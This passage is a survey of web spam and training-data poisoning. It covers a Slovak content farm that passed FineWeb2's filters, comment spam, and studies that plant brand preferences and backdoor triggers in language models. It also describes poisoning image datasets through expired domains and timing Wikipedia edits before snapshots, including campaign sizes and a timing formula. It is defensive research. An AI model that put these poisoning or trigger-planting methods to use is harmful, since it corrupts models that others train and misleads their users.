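The farm has 1,408,437 documents, 5.32% of the Slovak corpus. They average 1,011 words, against 438 for the whole corpus, so they make up 12.3% of its words. The farm uses 2,851 subdomains of firebaseapp.com and web.app, the domains of Google's free hosting service, Firebase. The subdomains have names like "akozbohatnut", Slovak for "how to get rich", followed by random letters. Each page combines scraps from cryptocurrency glossaries, news stories and unrelated questions and answers, and some pages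 switch into Czech or Slovenian halfway through.

The recipe checks language, text quality and duplication, and the farm passed all three checks. Language-detection software gives each document a confidence score for being Slovak, and FineWeb2 keeps documents that score at least 0.667. The farm's pages averaged 0.98 because most of the scraps are Slovak. The quality rules look for problems such as odd lengths, stray symbols and heavy repetition, but a long page made of other people's sentences can look normal on all of these. The duplicate check compares whole documents, and since every farm page is a different patchwork, none had enough near-copies to reach even a lenient threshold for duplicates.

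Stricter filters would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%. Šuppa and colleagues tried requiring a language score of at least 0.9, at most two near-copies, and agreement among three other language detectors. These settings kept 86.6% of the farm's pages but only 52% of the other Slovak pages.

A method from 2005 might have worked better. Ntoulas and colleagues mention that three of them had earlier studied "cut-and-paste" spam by looking for phrases that appear on many different pages. This could catch a patchwork that is unique as a whole but made of phrases that exist elsewhere. It would take more computing than comparing whole documents, and it only works if the collection includes the pages the spammer copied from or other pages that copied the same scraps.

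The farm was almost absent before 2022, rose sharply late that year, and peaked at 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023. By the last crawl in the corpus, from 2024, its share had fallen to 0.39%. The farm was already unusually large in a crawl from around the start of October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so ChatGPT can't explain the start of its growth. A simple program that copies and pastes text could have produced all of the farm's documents.

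### Checking the findings by hand

A native speaker of Slovak then labelled a sample of documents without knowing where they came from or why the researchers had picked them. A document counted as defective if it was unusable or wasn't really Slovak. Across its three runs, the agent had made seven distinct findings:

| Finding | Share of documents | Documents labelled | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|---|
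| Firebase content farm | 5.32% | 19 | 74% |
| Adult spam made of jumbled words | 0.39% | 19 | 84% |
| Adult spam stuffed with keywords | 0.36% | 12 | 83% |
| Machine-translated health articles | 0.28% | 14 | 7% |
| Adult pages that funnel visitors elsewhere | 0.20% | 20 | 100% |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 21 | 81% |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% |

The three groups of adult spam overlap heavily, as do the two groups of Czech text. In a random sample of 25 other documents, the annotator judged 8% defective. The Firebase farm's defect rate is clearly higher, but with only 19 labels it could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. Some of the Firebase pages that passed may belong to honest people, since the agent's rule covers everything on the two Firebase domains.

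The annotator accepted 13 of the 14 machine-translated articles. They come from a group of hundreds of seemingly hijacked domains that carry the same Russian health and lifestyle articles in Slovak translation. The agent considered the group another content farm, and it looks like a clear case of scaled content abuse under Google's rules. The annotator thought the articles read like usable Slovak. Partway through the labelling, the researchers clarified that fluent text is still junk if the page exists only to place links, keywords or advertising. The annotator had assigned 12 of the 14 labels before this clarification, and kept them after reviewing them.

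### What the audit cost

The agent recorded each finding as a database condition that anyone can rerun without AI. For the farm, the condition selects every document whose address ends in .firebaseapp.com or .web.app. Running all seven conditions over 26.5 million documents took 0.7 seconds. Classifying every document with the same language model would cost about $90,000 with the software the researchers used, or $12,000 at bare token prices, and a corpus builder would have to pay again for each new crawl.

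Šuppa and colleagues point out that the comparison makes the tests look better than they are. The tests are fast because they use addresses, language scores and profanity counts that other programs had already computed for the entire corpus. They also catch only patterns that somebody has already found. A spammer who moves to another free host escapes the test for the farm completely, but a text classifier might still detect the spam.

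The agent wasn't necessary for finding the farm either. The researchers also showed the same model 300 documents chosen in advance, with no tools and no chance to explore. A random selection, which should include about 16 of the farm's pages, revealed the farm at a cost of $1.22. Selecting documents with low language scores worked best and led to four confirmed findings, more than any single run of the agent. However, the agent could also measure exactly how large each problem was and work out why the filters had missed it.

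A spam farm supplied an eighth of the words in a public corpus, and any Slovak speaker would probably have found it within a few hours of reading. At the price of the Slovak sample, having a model read a random sample from each of FineWeb2's thousand or so languages would cost roughly $1,200. Finding a native speaker of each language to check the results would be harder. This audit had one speaker, who labelled 255 documents, and it didn't measure how much spam the tests miss or whether removing the farm improves a model.

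Hindsight does give corpus builders one advantage over Google. The farm had almost disappeared from the newest crawl, and the test still removes all its pages from the older crawls. A spammer can change a live site after a ranking update but can't edit an archived copy. Removing the pages afterward helps only with models that haven't been trained yet.

### Learned quality filters

FineWeb2's rules don't assess whether a page is worth reading, but two influential English corpora from 2024 were also filtered with classifiers that do. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 score several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The company then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, ran it over a huge corpus, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which made up less than a tenth of the text.

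DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) trained the same type of classifier as the Olmo team, and used chosen examples of good text instead of scoring pages. The examples were popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a collection of instructions and responses that came mostly from chatbots. DCLM kept the tenth of the corpus that resembled them most. The classifier adds up evidence from single words and pairs of words, so it is fast enough for billions of pages but captures little of what a passage means as a whole.

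Like Panda, both methods start with careful judgments of a small sample and train a lightweight program to imitate them on everything else. But Google relied on human raters and could consider the whole site. These classifiers learned from a language model's scores or a choice of examples, and they use only the text, so they can't distinguish a university's page from one on any of 2,851 throwaway subdomains.

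A learned filter might well have rejected the Firebase farm, since a jumble of cryptocurrency definitions has little educational value. The translated health articles would probably have had a better chance of passing, because they explain one subject at length in coherent prose.

Panda was also more likely to stay effective, because Google kept the formula secret, compared it with users' complaints and revised it repeatedly. Nayak said that Google drops signals that stop working as the web changes. The FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Olmo teams published their classifiers, so spammers can test their pages against them. Few have had much reason to do so yet, because a place in a training corpus brings in no visitors.

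### Fluent text and the reputation of the host

Most of the features that caught spam in 2006 fail on text written by a language model. Suppose the weedkiller manufacturer has a chatbot write 10,000 articles about lawns, each recommending its product once. The articles would compress like any other prose, contain the usual share of common words, and have ordinary word sequences, because a language model writes by choosing likely next words. The old features are still useful against older kinds of spam, such as the jumbled adult pages in the Slovak corpus, which got through FineWeb2's filters.

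Better text classifiers won't fully solve this, because the text may have nothing wrong with it. A search engine has reason to demote a fluent translation that adds nothing to the original, but a corpus builder who is short of Slovak text might reasonably want to keep it. The 10,000 lawn articles are a problem because they all serve one company's interest, which nobody can see from a single article.

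Content farm text becomes visible when someone looks at many pages from the same source, so judging whole hosts still works against spam produced in bulk. One rule about the web address picked out 1.4 million Slovak pages that three kinds of filter had passed. Spammers' hosts also tend to look alike. Ntoulas and colleagues list some signs from their earlier research, including long host names, names full of dashes and digits, and sites where every page has about the same number of words. Fluent writing doesn't remove these signs, though a spammer who knows about them can avoid most of them. A corpus builder could start by listing which domains supply the most text in each language and each crawl. A domain that suddenly supplies more than a third of a crawl is worth checking, and even someone who doesn't speak Slovak could spot it on such a list.

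What should count as a host is less obvious. If a builder treats every Firebase subdomain as a separate site, the farm becomes 2,851 sites with about 500 pages each, and none of them stands out much. If the builder treats all of Firebase as one site, its honest users share the spammers' penalty. A reasonable compromise for a corpus would be to cap how much text any free hosting service can supply, and to read a sample before blocking a service outright. The cap would have removed most of the farm's text, which made up 12% of the words, with little effect on anyone else.

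Assistants that search through Google benefit at least partly from its site-level quality score. According to Nayak, the Gemini app can base answers on a faster search system called FastSearch. It uses a model that matches questions to documents by meaning and can do badly on rare questions. Content farms have always written for rare questions because fewer sites compete to answer them.

None of this stops a spammer who needs only a few pages. The manufacturer's ten articles on its own well-kept website are too few to stand out, and a comment planted on a respectable forum benefits from the forum's reputation.

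## Comment spam, from blog links to pretraining data

A blog's comment section lets strangers write on a page they don't own. By the early 2000s, spammers were using software to post links in blog comments, guestbooks and forums. These links passed on PageRank like any others, and a link on a trusted blog also passed on trust. Some readers clicked the links too. Shin, Gupta and Myers point out in *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator* that forums attract spammers partly because nobody can blacklist a forum that has useful content. Crawlers save the comments on a page along with the article, so a stranger's text can now end up in a pretraining corpus.

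### Nofollow

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced `rel="nofollow"`, an attribute that a website could add to a link. Google would give such links no credit when it ranked pages. Blog software would add the attribute to every link a visitor posted, so most bloggers wouldn't have to do anything. The makers of WordPress, Blogger, LiveJournal and several other programs had already signed on, and the search engines MSN Search and Yahoo supported the plan.

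Nofollow works without anyone having to tell spam from honest comments because it removes the credit for links in both. Google stressed that the attribute wasn't a negative vote for the site where the comment appeared, so bloggers could adopt it without fear of hurting their own rankings.

Spammers could respond by posting more. Suppose the weedkiller manufacturer posts its link on 1,000 blog pages that each have 50 links and the average PageRank score of 1. The comments add 1,000 × 0.85 × 1/50 = 17 points to the product page's score. If 90% of the blogs then adopt nofollow, the comments add only 1.7 points. The manufacturer can give up or post on 10,000 blogs to get the 17 points back, which takes little extra effort if software does the posting.

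Bloggers saw the problem immediately. Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, was optimistic but reported Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would keep spamming in case they hit an undefended site. *More Spam To Follow* (2005), a blog post published three days after the announcement, welcomed the attribute but predicted it would very likely make comment spam worse.

### Did comment spam fall?

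The available counts of comment spam all rose. In *Spam Statistics*, the blogger jjwiseman (2005) reported that a filter had rejected about 650 comments a day from late November 2004 to late January 2005, and 1,027 a day over the next 39 days. The increase began around the time blogs started to adopt nofollow, but a single blog's spam can rise for many reasons.

Larger counts come from Akismet, a filtering service that launched in late 2005. According to WordPress' *Akismet*, a chapter in a history of the blogging software, Akismet's developer first tried a plugin that altered the comment form, but spammers learned to bypass it within hours. Akismet instead compares each new comment with spam that site owners have reported, so a report from one owner helps protect all the others. The service had caught its first billion spam comments by March 2007 (ma.tt, *one billion spams*, 2007), and the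 next billion took 108 days (Akismet, *Two Billion*). In November 2007, Gardner's *Akismet Numbers Paint Picture of Comment Spam* calculated that about 8% of the 3.67 billion comments Akismet had checked were legitimate. Akismet's *A Spammy Year in Review* (2012) reported more than 120 million spam comments a day that December.

These totals also grew because more sites installed Akismet. Counts from a single site avoid that problem, but they can still change with the site's readership. Language Log's *A million (spam) comments* reported an average of 827 spam comments a day over the 1,220 days from April 2008, rising to several thousand a day as the blog became more popular.

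WordPress developers argued in 2007 about whether to drop nofollow, but WordPress kept it. Mark Jaquith wrote in *Should make nofollow implementation cleaner and easier to remove* that it "didn't appreciably stop comment spam". Another developer replied that its purpose was to mark which links came from outsiders, not to stop spam. A third pointed out that nobody had measured its effect. Being the first to remove it was also risky, since spammers might flock to the one blogging program whose links still counted.

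Nofollow didn't keep comment sections clean. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reports that even Google's own blog for webmasters eventually closed its comments, most of which were off-topic or spam. Counts of comment spam can't show how much there would have been without nofollow, or measure its direct effect, which was on rankings. A search engine that ignores comment links is protected from them however many there are, but the people who run the sites still have to delete the comments.

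### The chance that a comment reaches a corpus

A comment can influence a language model without containing a link, because the model learns from the words. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would get through the pipeline that produced the web text for Olmo 3. They call their method HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

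P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. The researchers estimated the first by looking for comment software on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. They then replaced real comments in archived copies with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the pipeline. They posted nothing on live websites. The table applies their percentages to a million crawled pages.

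| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on addresses, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the overall chance is about 0.13%. The rules account for three quarters of the pages lost in filtering. The quality classifier, the only filter designed to assess whether a page is worth reading, removes the fewest. Deduplication made no difference.

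None of the filters is designed to detect planted comments. They accept or reject whole pages, and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds to improve their chances, but survival didn't rise significantly, which is consistent with the rest of the page mostly determining the outcome.

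Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which would be about 73 million pages in the August 2026 crawl.

The estimate also doesn't account for moderation. It assumes that an attacker can comment on any page that has comments, and that the comment will still be there when the crawler arrives. In a separate count of pages with comment software, the researchers found that only 23% had a form that people could use without an account. They acknowledge that protections they couldn't see in the archived pages may make the real opportunity smaller. The 0.13% is therefore better read as the chance for a comment that nobody blocks or deletes.

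### Why advertisements don't work

Advertisers can also pay to put text on other people's pages on a huge scale. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty. Web pages typically load advertisements by running a program in the visitor's browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running such programs.

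Even a crawler that runs the ad scripts picks up little text from advertisers. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, 76% of the ad slots held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but all of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray computer code, not text written by advertisers.

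Advertising networks isolate advertisements for their own reasons, and this isolation also protects corpus builders. The finding doesn't cover sponsored articles, which the site's owner publishes as ordinary text.

### What planted comments did to small models

To test whether such comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They mixed in questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. This planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads.

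The researchers then gave each model new questions and compared the probabilities it assigned to two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. A score of 50% means no preference, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added before and after instruction tuning (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant).

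| Parameters | Before: 0.001% | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, every raw model shifted by about 20 points. The smallest model kept 40% of that shift after tuning, and the largest kept 14%. The tuning data contained no planted text, and it isn't clear why tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models.

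The results in the table are for text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily find. Plain text without labels, which most resembles an ordinary comment, affected the raw models almost as strongly. After tuning, its effect on the two largest models was close to zero.

Small gains after tuning may not mean much, since the researchers tested only 20 new questions for each pair of companies. The test also compared two prepared answers and didn't examine what a model would write for a customer choosing a car. The trend is encouraging for defenders, but even the largest model is tiny by commercial standards, so someone would have to repeat the experiment on much larger models to confirm it.

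### The 250-document result

An attacker can also try to plant a trigger, a rare string that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in a prompt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of such an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had usually expressed the amount of poison needed as a percentage, which would imply that large models are very hard to poison.

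The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Every poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 indicated noticeable gibberish.

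The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, although further training on clean text gradually weakened that trigger's effect. The pattern also held when they planted triggers during fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

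A likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so more clean text teaches the model nothing else about it. In contrast, thousands of other pages discuss the safety of weedkillers, and many of them will contradict the manufacturer. Souly and colleagues didn't test beliefs or recommendations, so 250 documents may be far too few to change a model's answers about a product. They also didn't test whether triggers planted in pretraining still work after the tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through.

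The experiment by Graf and colleagues gives a hint about beliefs. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 709-million-parameter model at one poison rate read about as much planted text as a 65-million-parameter model at ten times that rate. The shifts before tuning were similar too:

| Planted tokens, approximate | Shift in 65M model | Shift in 709M model |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000–280,000 | 9.5 points | 11.1 points |
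| 2.6–2.8 million | 18.6 points | 17.6 points |

So the absolute amount of planted text may matter more than its share for preferences as well, at least in small models before tuning. But 280,000 tokens is still a lot of text, about 5,600 comments in the finished corpus if each is about 50 tokens long. Tuning also reduced the larger model's shift from 11.1 points to 1.5.

### How large a campaign would be

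At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. Most of those pages have no comments. On pages that do, about 4% of planted comments survive extraction and filtering, so the attacker would need to plant about 6,300 comments.

Combining the two studies this way probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of the comments Graf and colleagues tested. They also contained gibberish, whereas the 4% survival rate was measured on fluent questions and answers.

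In sheer volume, 6,300 comments would be invisible. Akismet's *99.99% Spam Detection Accuracy* gives an average of about 7.5 million blocked spam items an hour, so the service stops that many every three seconds. But if filters catch some of the comments, the attacker has to post more:

| Comments that get past spam filters | Comments needed | Equivalent in Akismet's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,300 | 3 seconds |
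| 1 in 10 | 63,000 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 630,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63 million | 8 hours |

The last row corresponds to the 99.99% accuracy that Akismet claims. If every site had a filter that good against this kind of comment, an attacker would need almost as many comments as there are pages with comments in the August 2026 crawl. Akismet's *Spam shall not pass* says the service protects more than 100 million websites, but many other sites have weaker filters or none.

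Comments are easier for a filter to recognize when they have to contain an unusual string or a link. An attacker planting a trigger has to repeat the same odd string in every comment, so a service that pools reports could block the rest of the campaign once a few site owners had complained. Traditional comment spam has a similar weakness because it has to include a link. The weedkiller manufacturer could instead post thousands of differently worded opinions that name its product but contain no links, and many site owners would see no reason to report them.

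Moderators also have to delete spam before the crawler visits, and they can't tell when that will be. A comment deleted later stays in the archived copy.

### Poison Fountain and Nepenthes

Some opponents of AI already serve bad text to crawlers on purpose, which gives some evidence of what happens outside a simulation. The service Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can show to crawlers in place of their own pages. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense to waste their time.

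Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched Common Crawl for output from such tools at addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three sites: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 14 from Poison Fountain and 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit. The tools' developers ran all three sites. Five other disclosed sites contributed nothing, for reasons that included blocking AI crawlers and limiting how fast visitors could load pages.

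The researchers then ran both fresh output from the tools and unfiltered pages from Common Crawl through copies of the filters behind three well-known text corpora.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the filters more often than ordinary web pages in two of the three pipelines, largely because it is in English and most of the web isn't. The rule that usually removed it requires most words to contain a letter, and it rejects genuine technical documentation even more often. Small formatting changes also had large effects. In an imitation of the homemade tarpit, FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of pages whose paragraphs ended with a full stop, but 16.4% of pages whose paragraphs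 didn't.

Filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, close to the 95.0% they kept of real code from GitHub. Three annotators had checked a sample by hand and found that 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code was defective. Filtering barely lowered that share, to 65.2%. However, StarCoder2's training code comes from repositories, so the files could reach the model only if somebody uploaded them to one.

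Only one page is known to have reached a published corpus. Zhang and colleagues scanned two crawls' worth of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found a single Nepenthes page. It described something as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language software scored it 98.5% likely to be English. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in those crawls, so about 3% got through, matching the prediction from the researchers' copy of the filters. This gives some support to estimating inclusion stage by stage, as Graf and colleagues did, but it rests on one page.

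These documents probably haven't harmed any model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train models on them, and although there are more than 250, they don't share a trigger or promote the same claim. But the tests show that the filters miss broken code as well as false statements.

### Keeping comments out of a corpus

The simplest defence is to drop comment sections when extracting a page's text. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85% of the pages with comment software, so rules for a few common programs might cover most such pages. The rules would also take little compute to run. Common Crawl stores the original code of each page, so a corpus builder can remove comments from old crawls too.

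Removing comments also removes honest ones, some of which correct errors in the article or answer a reader's question. Forums consist entirely of visitors' posts, so a rule against everything written by visitors would also remove good forum answers, the kind of text that the Olmo team's classifier favoured.

Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of the same page from different crawls to see what visitors have added. A new paragraph on a ten-year-old article is more suspicious than the original text, but it could also be a sincere comment from a late reader. The comparison therefore seems more useful for choosing what to inspect than for deleting text automatically.

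Some corpus builders use language models to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed nearly all the planted gibberish, and a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers remained in only 6.7% of documents. But claims that one company was better than another remained in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects mainly against triggers, and the builder has to pay to run a model on every page.

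Checking the content would cover more cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing whether code runs properly and whether factual claims are true. But when they asked six language models to find defects in Poison Fountain's output, the models' answers agreed only weakly to moderately with those of human annotators. The researchers also suggest following the forums where people announce such tools. That would have revealed all three of the sites they found in Common Crawl with almost no effort, but it would miss spammers who don't announce their tools.

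### Could there be a nofollow for training?

Blog software could mark each comment as text from a visitor, and corpus builders could agree to skip marked text or use less of it. As in 2005, a few software makers could cover much of the web with an update, and nobody would have to decide which comments were spam. The existing nofollow attribute might already help, since visitors probably wrote any block of text whose links all carry it.

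Corpus builders would have to read the marks before they extract the text, because extraction discards them. Copying can also remove the marks. *Nofollow tag* (2005), in Wikipedia's newspaper The Signpost, reported a developer's warning that sites copying Wikipedia probably wouldn't keep nofollow on the links. A copied comment without its mark would look like part of the article. Pages already in the archive wouldn't have marks either, so builders would still need rules for recognizing old comment sections.

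Search engines lost little by ignoring comment links, because they had plenty of other links to count. A model builder who skips comments loses the text itself, which matters most in languages with little text. Graf and colleagues warn that these languages are also easier to saturate with planted comments. A builder could reasonably skip marked text in English, but keep it in Slovak and sample it less often.

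Spammers would probably keep posting, as they did after 2005, and site owners would still have to clean up. AI search assistants that read live pages, including Reddit threads, would need to respect the marks separately. The marks also can't protect a corpus from a site's own owner, such as the developer of a tarpit or someone who has just bought a respected domain.

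## Expired domains and rented reputation

The holder of a domain name pays for a fixed period, and anyone can register the name if the payments stop. Other sites' links still lead to the same address, so the new holder inherits whatever search ranking those links support. A spammer can also pay the owner of a working site to host a page, a practice marketers call parasite SEO.

Both tactics work because search engines, like TrustRank, attach trust to a site's name. Suppose a gardening club lets its domain lapse while a botanical garden still links to it. The weedkiller manufacturer could register the name and get the botanical garden's endorsement for the price of registration.

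### Google's two rules

Google introduced rules against expired domain abuse and rented reputation in March 2024. It defines expired domain abuse as buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings, with content of little or no value to users. Its examples are affiliate content on a former government agency's site, medical products on a former medical charity's site, and casino content on a former elementary school's site. Building a useful new site on an expired domain doesn't break the rule.

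The site reputation policy covers rented space, where a site publishes an outside party's content mainly because the site already ranks well. One of Google's examples is a medical site that hosts a low-quality "best casinos" page. The casino page gets an advantage because Google generally presumes that a page is as good as the rest of its domain. The same presumption helps honest sites, such as a newspaper whose new article has no links yet. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) cites a practitioner's estimate that a placement costs from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host.

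Google gave site owners two months to comply. In early May 2024, the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking. Forbes and the Wall Street Journal had already blocked theirs. Google's staff imposed the penalties by hand, as "manual actions" against the coupon sections, not the whole sites. According to Rijo, Google held back an automated version because it wanted to be exceedingly careful.

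Reviewers have to distinguish a parasite from an ordinary business partnership, and Google has changed how they do it. At first, a publisher could defend a section by showing that its own editors were closely involved. Google removed that exception in November 2024, as Rijo recounts in *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate* (2026). Google's August 2026 criteria make editorial oversight central again. Reviewers now consider whether a section matches the host's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears on other sites, but no single factor is decisive.

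Under these criteria, a newspaper can keep a coupon section that a specialist company helps to run if the newspaper selects the offers, links to the section from its home page and takes responsibility for it. Google would probably act against a business publication that hosts an article about CBD oils with no named author, no link from the main page and text copied from a marketplace that sells the oils.

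### Lapsed domains in image datasets

Training data can have the same weakness. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten datasets used to train image models. These datasets were lists of web addresses, most of them paired with captions. The publishers left out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user had to download them from the original sites. Whoever owned a domain on the day of the download decided what the user received. The researchers called this "split-view poisoning", because the publisher and users see different things at the same address.

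They looked up every domain in the datasets and counted those that no longer existed. They then worked out how many images a buyer could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share $1,000 could buy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
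| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets were generally easier to poison, but new ones were vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it came out and found that $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images.

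Even a much smaller share can be enough. The researchers trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total. They couldn't change the captions, so they picked images whose captions already contained the label they wanted. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack got a chosen picture flagged as obscene more than 90% of the time.

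To find out whether anyone still downloaded the images on these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and answered every request for an image with "not found". They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for listed images. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

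"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison a dataset. The paper describes a search of Conceptual Captions 3M for domains that had changed both their owners and their images. Only one of these domains had more than ten images, and it belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every request.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

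Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on text that needs only a few minutes' control of a page. Many language datasets include Wikipedia text, usually from the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a false statement stays in a snapshot permanently if it is on the page when the snapshot program copies it.

English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The program took nearly a day and copied articles in order of their ID numbers, at about the same speed each time. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article:

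copy time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copy time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Wikipedia published when each snapshot started but not when the program copied each article. An attacker could work that out from the public edit history by checking which edits appeared in the last snapshot. If the program reached the weedkiller article nine hours after the last snapshot began, it would probably take about as long next time, and the manufacturer could make its edit shortly before then.

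The predictions were usually within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the actual snapshot time. Because that estimate was also uncertain, an attacker would have to make the edit about an hour early on average, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. The researchers calculated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would stop anyone from reaching that figure. However, an attacker targeting a single article doesn't need to poison that many, and can try again at the next snapshot.

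Of the Wikipedias examined in 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and the timing of the copying is easier to predict. The median share of articles that could be poisoned was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Datasets in other languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English datasets do.

### Hashes, random order and delays

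A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset's publisher lists the hash of every image, users can discard any download that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning, provided the publisher calculated the hashes before an attacker changed any images.

Maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Hashes only help if users check them. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, but almost none of the programs for downloading them checked the hashes. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

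Hashes also reject many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as a site shrinking its pictures to load faster. A strict check would throw away 62% of the available images. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

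The researchers proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order or hold each snapshot back while editors check it. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if articles were copied in random order over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't time an edit, and a single edit would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time. Holding the snapshot back would let it include trusted editors' later corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%. Both defences are weaker for articles that few people watch, and an attacker can get around the random order by repeatedly restoring the edit.

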